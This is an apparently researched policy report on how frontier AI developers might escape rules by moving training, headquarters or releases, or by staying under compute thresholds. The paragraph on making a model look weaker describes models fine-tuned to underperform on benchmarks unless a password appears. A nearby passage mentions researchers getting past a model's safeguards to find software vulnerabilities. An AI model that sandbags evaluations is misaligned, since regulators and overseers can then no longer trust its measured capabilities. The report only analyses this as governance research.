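Japan has one of the most permissive copyright laws for AI training. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to copy works for data analysis, including commercial analysis, if the purpose is not to enjoy the works. The exception does not cover copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. If copyright strongly influenced where developers trained, some would probably have moved their training to Japan. OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in 2024, but that does not show that it trains models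 there. Export controls explain Tencent's use of chips in Japan better than copyright does.

Where a company trains a model can affect whether a court rules on the training. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court. Getty claimed, among other things, that Stability had infringed its copyright by copying its photographs for training. It dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that any of the training had taken place in the UK, so the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful.

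Getty still pursued a second copyright claim, arguing that the finished model was an infringing article that Stability had imported into Britain. If Getty had won, British copyright law would in effect have applied to models sold in Britain, and the location of the training servers would have mattered much less. In November 2025 the court rejected the claim because the model's weights don't store copies of the photographs. The case doesn't show that Stability trained abroad to escape British law. Stability needed thousands of chips and could have gone overseas simply to find cloud capacity.

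The European Union has tried to make the location of training irrelevant to its copyright rules. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright owners to opt out of data mining. Recital 106 adds that this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright standards elsewhere. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, and lawyers disagree about how far EU copyright law can apply to copying done outside the EU. The duty to have a policy is less open to challenge because it depends on placing the model on the EU market.

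The British government consulted on a copyright exception that would let owners opt out. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI opposed the opt-out and asked for a broader exception, which it presented as a way for Britain to attract AI investment. This was lobbying, which Kane listed among banks' responses to regulation, and it cost OpenAI almost nothing. The submission is evidence of which law OpenAI wanted, but not that the company had moved any training or had firm plans to.

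American copyright law has already cost one frontier developer far more than the state safety laws could. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. There is no public sign that Anthropic responded by moving its training to Japan. The comparison is imperfect, because the judge had found training on lawfully bought books to be fair use, so Anthropic could avoid a repeat by changing how it got its books rather than where it trained.

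### xAI's turbines across the state line

xAI's move was much shorter. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a huge data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the local utility could supply it with power. The company began running gas turbines without air permits, on the view that temporary units didn't need permits. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and nearby residents objected strongly. In July 2025 the county health department, which handles air permits in Memphis, approved 15 turbines.

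xAI's second Memphis data centre is close to the Mississippi border, and the company put turbines to power it on the Mississippi side, in Southaven, where an affiliate bought a former power station. Mississippi's environmental regulator allowed temporary turbines to run for up to a year without a permit.

The dispute was over whether a gas turbine on a trailer is a "nonroad engine", like a portable generator on a building site, or a stationary source of pollution that needs a permit. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that turbines like these are not nonroad engines. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines for Southaven in March. The permit covered future operation, but the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sued xAI for having run turbines there without one. An order to retire turbines followed in August 2026.

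xAI moved its power supply across the state border but left the chips in Memphis where they were, so it did not move training. The federal Clean Air Act applied on both sides, but the move changed which agency applied it, much as Countrywide changed its regulator when it became a thrift.

Nobody outside xAI knows how much permits influenced its choice of Southaven. The timing fits arbitrage, since the company turned to Mississippi after a year of conflict over its turbines in Memphis. But the site would have been attractive under any permit regime, because it was near the new data centre and had already housed a power station, and Mississippi offers tax breaks to data centres. Most likely, xAI wanted power as soon as possible, and a lenient regulator was one of several reasons it could get it quickly in Southaven.

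Even a temporary exemption could be valuable, because a developer racing its competitors may gain more from running a gigawatt-scale data centre six months early than it would pay in fines. The EPA's rule came within about a year of the Southaven purchase, which is quick by the standards of banking regulation, but by then the turbines had been running for months.

### No documented move because of a safety rule

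As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that a frontier developer has moved training because of an AI safety rule. The laws give developers little reason to move, because a developer that keeps its customers in California, New York and the EU gains almost nothing by training elsewhere.

The lack of cases is still fairly weak evidence about what developers would do under stricter laws, since the present ones are new and barely enforced. Developers can also easily move training without anyone noticing. They rarely announce where a run will take place, and a developer that drops New York from its list of sites for a new data centre leaves no public record of the decision. Even the move to Southeast Asia, which involved some of the world's largest technology companies, came to light partly through people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

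## Can an AI company escape rules by moving its headquarters or incorporation?

A developer that trains a model abroad usually keeps its headquarters and legal parent where they were, but it could instead move those and leave its servers in place. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote that private AI companies "can generally relocate easily". They worried that if one country tried to regulate AI, governments would compete for companies and development would be no more responsible than before.

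"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development", a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, is mainly about how competition between developers can weaken safety. It covers relocation in one sentence, without evidence, and adds in a footnote that regulatory competition can sometimes raise standards. The claim that developers could relocate to avoid rules was reasonable in 2019, when OpenAI, where all three worked, had roughly a hundred employees and rented its computing power. A frontier developer in 2026 is far bigger and harder to move, and its home government treats it as a strategic asset.

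### What a new address changes

Under American law, the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, such as the duties of directors and the rights of shareholders. A company can escape those rules by reincorporating in another state, without changing what it makes or sells. After a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted that June to reincorporate in Texas. The next year Texas let companies stop small shareholders from suing directors on the company's behalf, and Tesla promptly limited such suits to investors with at least 3 per cent of its shares.

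Laws on frontier models mostly apply to training or sales, so reincorporating does little to change a developer's obligations under them. It matters to AI safety mainly when a developer has written safety into its corporate structure. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If either company reincorporated somewhere without that form, its directors' duties could change, but the company would still have the same obligations under California's SB 53.

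Moving a headquarters to another country matters more than moving it within the United States, because chip licences and investment reviews can both depend on a company's nationality. An AI company may therefore have good reasons to change its nationality that are unrelated to safety rules.

### Threats to leave California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with much heavier duties than SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused serious harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a $140 million training run, the maximum penalties would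 have been $14 million and $42 million.

OpenAI warned in a letter that month that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The letter did not say that OpenAI itself would leave, although Bloomberg reported at the time that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law, and that it had not come true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theatre and negotiating leverage.

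Wiener and Amodei had the stronger argument, because a developer that kept its Californian customers would have gained almost nothing by moving to Texas. But OpenAI's letter also raised the possibility that people might found new companies elsewhere because they disliked California's politics, which this argument doesn't address.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he plainly had the industry's location in mind, but nobody can say how much the warnings that developers would leave influenced him. A year later he signed SB 53, and the big San Francisco developers stayed. Because SB 53 imposes much lighter requirements, their staying is not much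 of a test of the earlier warnings.

The next report of a possible exit concerned charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm, which it wanted to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares. About $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions asked California's attorney general to make sure the plan complied with the state's charity law. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. An OpenAI spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, which leaves open whether the discussions took place.

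Leaving would probably not have helped. OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation, and California supervised it anyway. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, cites a state law that covers nonprofits from elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI would still have had plenty of business and assets there after moving its head office to Texas. Leaving suddenly during the review might also have looked like an attempt to remove charitable assets, and could have prompted the lawsuit that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

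### What the memorandum requires before a move

Under the memorandum, OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new for-profit company in California. But this commitment is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty that directors owe. If the directors decided in good faith that those duties required them to leave, they could argue that the memorandum allowed it.

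The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move either headquarters out of California, but it doesn't need permission. The notice must include all the material facts and doesn't count as filed until it is complete. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan and bill the nonprofit for their reasonable costs. Three weeks is short for an investigation, but it is long enough to ask a judge for an injunction, and the company could hardly move thousands of employees in that time.

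The wording may leave a small gap. The nonprofit must give notice before it consents to a move, but the memorandum doesn't list moving the for-profit company's headquarters among the decisions that need the nonprofit's written approval. A lawyer could argue that the company can relocate without asking for consent, so the notice requirement would never apply. In practice, the nonprofit could probably stop the move because it appoints the company's directors.

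Moving wouldn't end the agreement either. Both sides must consent in writing to terminate it, and disputes go to the state court in San Francisco. The memorandum also confirms that a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, and it requires advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to the committee's authority. These safety commitments would still bind OpenAI if it moved to Texas, at least on paper.

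In return, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote afterwards that he had told the attorney general the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Even so, California obtained a written statement about where the headquarters would be, which suggests that officials took a possible move seriously.

### Manus moves from Beijing to Singapore

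Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its operations as well as its registered address. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with a Chinese engineering team in Wuhan and Beijing. Zhang (2026) describes how it set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands and shifted operational control to a company in Singapore. Of its 120 employees, 40 core engineers moved and the rest lost their jobs.

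| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Butterfly Effect launched Manus |
| April 2025 | The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment |
| June to July 2025 | The company moved its headquarters to Singapore and announced the move |
| December 2025 | Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion |
| January 2026 | China's commerce ministry was reviewing the deal |
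| 27 April 2026 | China's planning agency blocked the deal and ordered the parties to undo it |

Manus was not a frontier developer and had no safety rule to escape. It moved to Singapore mainly to satisfy or get around American rules. Those rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury had raised questions about Benchmark's stake in Manus shortly before the move. A Singaporean company might also have found it easier to get Nvidia's advanced chips, according to *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026). But the Chinese government later blocked the company's deal with Meta.

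The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced its decision in a brief notice. The most likely legal basis is China's security review of foreign investment, which the agency runs with the commerce ministry under measures in force since January 2021. The measures let the government prohibit an investment on national security grounds or, if the investment is already complete, order the parties to sell what they bought and restore the earlier position. It is less clear why a review of investment in China should cover the sale of a company run from Singapore, but the measures include indirect investment, and Gordon reports that the authorities said Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

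The commerce ministry had another possible basis in export control law. It reviewed whether the core technology had been developed in China and, if so, whether the transfer abroad had complied with the law. China's list of restricted technologies includes some kinds of AI, including voice recognition and systems that personalise what users see. Such a rule regulates the transfer itself, so an unlicensed export remains a violation even if the company is now Singaporean.

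Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution. By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and earlier investors had received their money, so it was unclear how anyone could reverse the deal. But the Chinese government reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. By early May 2026 Meta was preparing to comply, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026).

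### Is the route through Singapore closed?

Zhang had called the manoeuvre "legal cosplay" in January, three months before the order. On this view, governments consider where engineers wrote the code and whose data trained the model, rather than where the holding company is registered, so a company that becomes important enough can't shed its origins. Mohan Belani, an entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that the case had disproved the assumption that a Singaporean company no longer had to satisfy Beijing. Other Chinese developers seem to agree. Semafor cites a report that Moonshot, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering dismantling their overseas holding structures.

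Several analysts blame Manus and Meta instead. Grace Shao, who writes about Chinese AI, said companies are supposed to move as part of a long-term operating strategy, not as a last-minute step. Manus left almost immediately after the Treasury's questions and agreed to sell itself to Meta less than six months later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called the sale "quite bold" and said anyone familiar with the field would have known the risk.

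The sequence of events slightly favours the narrower reading. Beijing reportedly approved the move to Singapore and stepped in only when Meta tried to buy the company. If Manus had stayed independent, it might still be operating there undisturbed. But founders and investors often relocate a company so that they can sell it later, and a move that works only until someone tries to buy the company is worth far less to them. A later sale of a company that left China early and kept few ties there would be better evidence of which reading is right.

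Manus should also have been among the easiest AI companies to move. It was small and built its agent largely on other companies' models, so it had no vast stock of chips to relocate. It moved its core team within months, which fits what Askell and colleagues wrote. But the founders, the technology and the buyer all remained within the Chinese government's reach.

Gordon expects some Chinese founders to set up abroad from the start. That would be harder for a government to prevent, since no existing company or technology crosses the border. These companies would also be harder to count, because they would not appear in Chinese records.

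### Could an American developer leave the country?

A Californian developer can move to Texas without permission from either state or the federal government. Leaving the United States would be much harder, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay by Anders Woodruff for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Woodruff considers a company that wants to escape the US government's leverage, perhaps because of political interference or strict federal safety rules. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, since renting from an American cloud provider would leave it exposed. Woodruff argues that the president could block such a move without any new law, and probably would.

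Control over chip exports is the strongest reason to think the government could stop a frontier developer from moving abroad. Taking a controlled chip out of the country is legally an export even if the owner doesn't change, so the government can require a licence and refuse it. Smuggling the chips out would also be hard, because a developer would have to move millions of them and smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Moving one million chips in batches of 5,000 would take 200 batches, all from data centres that the government could easily watch.

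The developer could abandon its American chips and buy new ones abroad, but the US government can also put pressure on chip manufacturers, because they depend on American equipment and software. The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips makes this even harder, because a developer that moved its parent company to Singapore would lose the rule's exception for buyers with an American parent.

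Woodruff's premise about cloud computing is probably right but less well supported. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply much of the frontier developers' computing power, and according to the essay, almost all of their AI data centres are in the United States. Woodruff concedes in a footnote that it is hard to find good estimates of where each developer's computing power is located. The premise could also become less true if developers build more capacity in Europe or the Gulf.

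Woodruff relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop money and intellectual property from leaving. The act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents have interpreted that requirement loosely, and Woodruff thinks losing frontier AI to another country would meet it. The company would need foreign banks, landlords and suppliers, so nearly every step of the move would involve a transaction the president could block.

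Courts have not always been this accommodating. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use the same act against TikTok, partly because the act protects the exchange of "informational materials". A developer could argue that model weights qualify, although the protection excludes some materials that export law already controls. Woodruff considers a recent ruling against Trump's tariffs a poor guide, because tariffs are taxes and here the government would be imposing an outright restriction. Even if the government eventually lost in court, it might still get its way, because a year of litigation could leave the developer a generation behind its competitors.

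The financial argument holds only if the government imposes sanctions. A sanctioned company would lose its American investors and bank accounts, and any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would turn it away, so it would struggle even to pay salaries. Ordinary foreign companies face none of this, and many raise money in New York. Financial sanctions would therefore add to the punishment for leaving when the government forbids it, but the need for finance would not stop a company that the government was willing to let go.

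### Staff, slow moves and moves to allies

Governments would find it harder to stop people from leaving than to stop chips. Woodruff accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, but thinks their knowledge would not be enough to compete with the companies they left. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the start of 2021 and had built a competitive model within about two years. However, they did so in San Francisco, with American investors and chips. A group that went abroad with the same knowledge would have to find both elsewhere.

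A company might also leave gradually. It could build its next few data centres abroad, hire there, and move its legal parent last, when little remained in the United States. Woodruff expects a substantial backlash to this as well, and notes that the company would still be tied to American banks and cloud providers. This is the least convincing part of the essay, because much of its argument rests on the uproar that a sudden departure would cause. The essay compares such a departure to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Each step of a gradual move, such as a new data centre in Norway, would look like ordinary expansion and cause no uproar. The Biden administration adopted a rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the government later dropped it.

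Each of those steps would make the next one easier, but the developer would need new chips every year or two, and the government could start refusing licences at any point. A gradual move would therefore help only if officials failed to notice, or didn't mind, until the company could do without American technology, which no frontier developer is close to doing.

Moving to an ally such as Britain or France might not put a company beyond US pressure, even though the United States would hardly treat either country like China. Woodruff argues that Washington has often been willing to coerce its allies. It pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, threatened allies that were slow to enforce chip controls against China, and used secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country, to make European companies leave Iran.

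In these cases, Washington wanted allies to help enforce its policy towards tax evaders or rivals. None involved an ally taking in an American company, which would be a new kind of dispute. Allies also have some leverage; the Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Woodruff's argument doesn't require sanctions on a whole country. The US government could prosecute the executives and cut off the company's access to American services while leaving the host country alone.

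The argument depends mainly on what the president wants. Woodruff cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called American dominance in AI a national security imperative, and similar views in the Biden administration. A president with these views would likely block a company from leaving, whatever its motive, so, as Woodruff notes, a threat to leave the country should carry little weight in negotiations over federal rules. States don't have the same protection. A president who disliked a California safety law would have no reason to stop a developer from moving to Texas to avoid it, and might even welcome the move.

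### The June 2026 order

Four months after the essay appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models it had released three days earlier, on 9 June 2026. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came in a letter received at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

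Accounts differ on who lost access. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, wrote that Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. Anthropic said in a statement that it had disabled them for all customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) repeats this and explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking only users in other countries wouldn't have complied with the order, which also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Access to the two models therefore ended everywhere, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

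The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested the technique and said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It objected publicly to the order but obeyed it, and trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, a step towards what some lawyers call de facto licensing.

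The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic wasn't trying to leave, but the episode still bears on Woodruff's argument. Model weights had looked like the easiest thing to take abroad, but the government showed that it can restrict them by letter whenever it chooses, without first going to Congress or a court.

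The order also covered Anthropic's own employees. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when both people are in the same San Francisco office. This fills part of the gap in Woodruff's premise about staff. The government may not be able to stop a French researcher from flying home to Paris, but it can cut off their access to the model beforehand and make it a crime for colleagues to send the weights afterwards.

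But the order also gave American developers a new reason to leave. A European company would not have received such a letter about a model it had trained in Europe, at least under the rules then in force. The Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, would have extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. A future president could revive that idea, so a developer based in Europe could still become subject to American export controls.

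### Austria's invitation

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that Europe "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" within the EU. The letter offered legal certainty, market access and capital, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (28 June 2026). Pröll also wrote that the company "would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. The letter did not explain how this would work, and Pröll acknowledged that people would doubt whether it was possible.

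Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and there is no public sign that it took up the idea. The Commission has not publicly replied to the letter either. Its officials had commented only on the American order, two weeks earlier. On 14 June a spokesperson said the Commission was assessing the practical consequences and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). The next day Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", China Daily (2026) reported.

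Virkkunen had already shown less interest in one possible part of the offer, EU equity stakes in AI labs. Pröll's letter mentioned capital and participation, but Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), published on the day of the American order, reported that the EU was unlikely to take such stakes. Two days after news of the letter broke, Washington lifted the controls, which removed the most urgent reason for a move.

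Pröll's invitation came from a place with stricter AI rules than Anthropic's home, which is close to the opposite of the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues feared. Moving would have given the company some protection from the American president but no relief from European safety law. Anthropic already had to follow the AI Act for models it sold in Europe, and it had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI while based in San Francisco, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the company was expected to face an EU investigation over incidents it had disclosed that summer.

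## Do developers withhold or reshape their models and products instead of moving?

A developer can change which rules apply to it without moving its headquarters or servers. It can leave a country out of a release, give a product a different legal label, or keep its best model for its own staff. These choices cost far less than relocating, and a developer can reverse most of them within days.

### Products that reached Europe late

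Since 2023 several companies have launched AI products elsewhere and made users in the EU wait.

| Product | What the company did | Reason it gave | Law involved | Arrival in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Left the EU out of an expansion to 180 countries, May 2023 | Talks with regulators | Privacy (GDPR) | July 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Paused the launch, June 2024 | The Irish regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts | Privacy (GDPR) | March 2025, at first for text chat only |
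| Apple Intelligence | Ruled out a launch on EU iPhones that year, June 2024 | Opening its systems to rivals could weaken privacy and security | Competition (Digital Markets Act) | Spring 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Said it would not release them in the EU, July 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment | Mainly privacy (GDPR) | Not under the Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 licences |
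| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Left out the EU at launch, December 2024 | It named no specific law | Unclear | February 2025 |

The AI Act probably had little to do with these delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began after all five decisions, and the companies that named a legal problem pointed to privacy or competition law. Four of the products arrived within about nine months. A company that keeps a product out of a market is obeying that market's rules, so waiting isn't arbitrage. It can be a form of lobbying, though, since users who miss a new feature may blame the regulator.

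Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, so it restricted European use through their licences rather than by blocking access to a website. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence for the image-reading models excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. The Llama 4 licence of April 2025 kept this restriction, which now covered the whole family because every Llama 4 model could read images. Both licences still let Europeans use products that other companies had built on the models. An American company could therefore build on Llama 4 and sell the result in Berlin, while a start-up based there could not build on it.

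The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address part of this manoeuvre. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. It may be a small firm that knows little about how Meta trained the model.

### Meta refuses the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

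Meta's refusal to sign the voluntary code didn't release it from any legal duty under the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission warned that it might ask such companies for more information. By September 2026 it had sent its first formal requests for information, to more than 30 providers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests covered how providers protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. The certification company Nemko points out that the requests were not findings against anyone. The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients, and there is no public sign that it has penalised Meta.

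Meta did avoid making extra commitments that regulators could hold it to. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could check whether OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping their commitments under the code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Against Meta, the office would have to argue from the shorter and vaguer text of the Act.

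### Three tiers of avoision

Changing a product's legal label is harder to spot than withholding the product. Yew and colleagues sort the ways of relabelling a product under the AI Act into three tiers, by how much of the law a company escapes.

The most ambitious strategies take a product outside the Act's scope. For example, a lender could run a credit-scoring model outside the EU and have an employee there use the score to decide on a European's loan. The lender would argue that only a human decision had entered the EU. The Act's drafters partly foresaw this, and Recital 22 extends the law to output that a company intends for use in the EU. Google made a related argument in Illinois, that a biometric privacy law could not apply to work done on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case.

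Other strategies use the Act's exemptions. AI developed and used solely for scientific research is exempt, so a company could put a commercial project in its research division, knowing the results would probably end up in a product. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's whaling programme, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research.

The last tier covers companies that accept the Act but aim for a less regulated category within it. AI systems for education generally count as high-risk, so a company could face fewer requirements by marketing its tutoring software as a general-purpose model that teachers may find useful.

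Most of these strategies were still hypothetical when Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025. Frontier developers have less use for the scope strategies than a lender would, because their European customers use the model directly. Developers have more reason to care about the research exemption and the "systemic risk" category, which depends largely on a compute threshold.

### Staying under a compute threshold

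The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop training just short of it. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations could cut it to 0.95 × 10^25, and the finished model would be almost as good. This is only practical for developers whose planned runs are slightly above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so xAI would have had to cut its training by four-fifths to get under the American threshold of 10^26.

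Distillation can save more compute. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, has it write text, and trains a small "student" model on that text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), while writing text takes about two.

| Step | Parameters × tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 500 billion × 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 |
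| Have the teacher write text | 500 billion × 1 trillion | 1 × 10^24 |
| Train the student, partly on that text | 30 billion × 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 |

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning counts toward a model's total, so the student model's total is 4.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than half the European threshold. The recital doesn't mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher model. If the developer never releases the teacher, the public sees only a model below the threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered expensive distilled models, but California's definition of a frontier model has no such clause.

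Developers can also stay below a threshold without trying to avoid it. By the same arithmetic, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek was short of chips, so it had good reason to economise on computation regardless of European law. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that once took 10^25 operations to reach would take 10^24 a little over two years later.

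Part of the improvement in models now comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Later reinforcement learning counts towards the training computation total, but the computation a finished model uses to answer a question doesn't. A developer can therefore get better results from a model that stays below the threshold by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies and picking the best answer.

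Because the Commission can also designate smaller models based on their capabilities, a developer has a reason to make a model look weaker. It could choose benchmarks on which the model scores poorly, or train the model to underperform on them. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude models so that a password in the prompt controlled how well they scored. They compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions only during tests. Doing this to mislead a regulator would be evasion rather than avoidance.

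If developers were deliberately staying under the regulatory thresholds, their models should cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. French company records show such a cluster at 49 employees, just below the 50 at which labour law adds many duties. No comparable cluster is on record for AI models, but it would be very hard to detect. Most frontier developers no longer publish how much computation they use, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, which is far too imprecise to distinguish 0.95 × 10^25 from 1.05 × 10^25.

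### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can avoid the duties that come with a release by not releasing the model. The developer still gets much of the benefit, because its own researchers can use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

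The internal version may also be more dangerous than the public one. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Kwon and Casper explain that developers often give staff "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse harmful requests. An internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Kwon and Casper found gaps in how the AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill all treat internal use.

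Some of the gaps come from undefined words. In California and New York, a large developer must review its risk assessments before it decides to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A developer could have hundreds of engineers use a model every day and call it a trial. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has a wider gap. It would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a model used only internally.

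The AI Act is harder to interpret because it treats models and systems differently. Its rules for models depend on placing them on the market, but its rules for systems also apply when a provider puts one into service for its own use. Pistillo argues that internal use can therefore fall under the Act. To make a model useful to staff, a developer has to connect it to tools and company data, which turns it into a system, and Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market if it is part of a system in service. The recital excludes non-essential internal processes, but this exclusion arguably doesn't cover a model that helps to build the developer's next commercial model. Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

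Even on that reading, the Act covers a provider's own use only "in the Union", and most frontier developers do most of their research in California. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad. To avoid this, a developer could cut off its European offices from the model. That would inconvenience the engineers there, but it would cost much less than moving a headquarters.

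Internal models also change too often for periodic reviews. Developers release public models in versions because customers want consistent behavior. Kwon and Casper describe an internal model that a developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February, while connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure. Under the state laws and the European code, the developer largely decides which changes matter.

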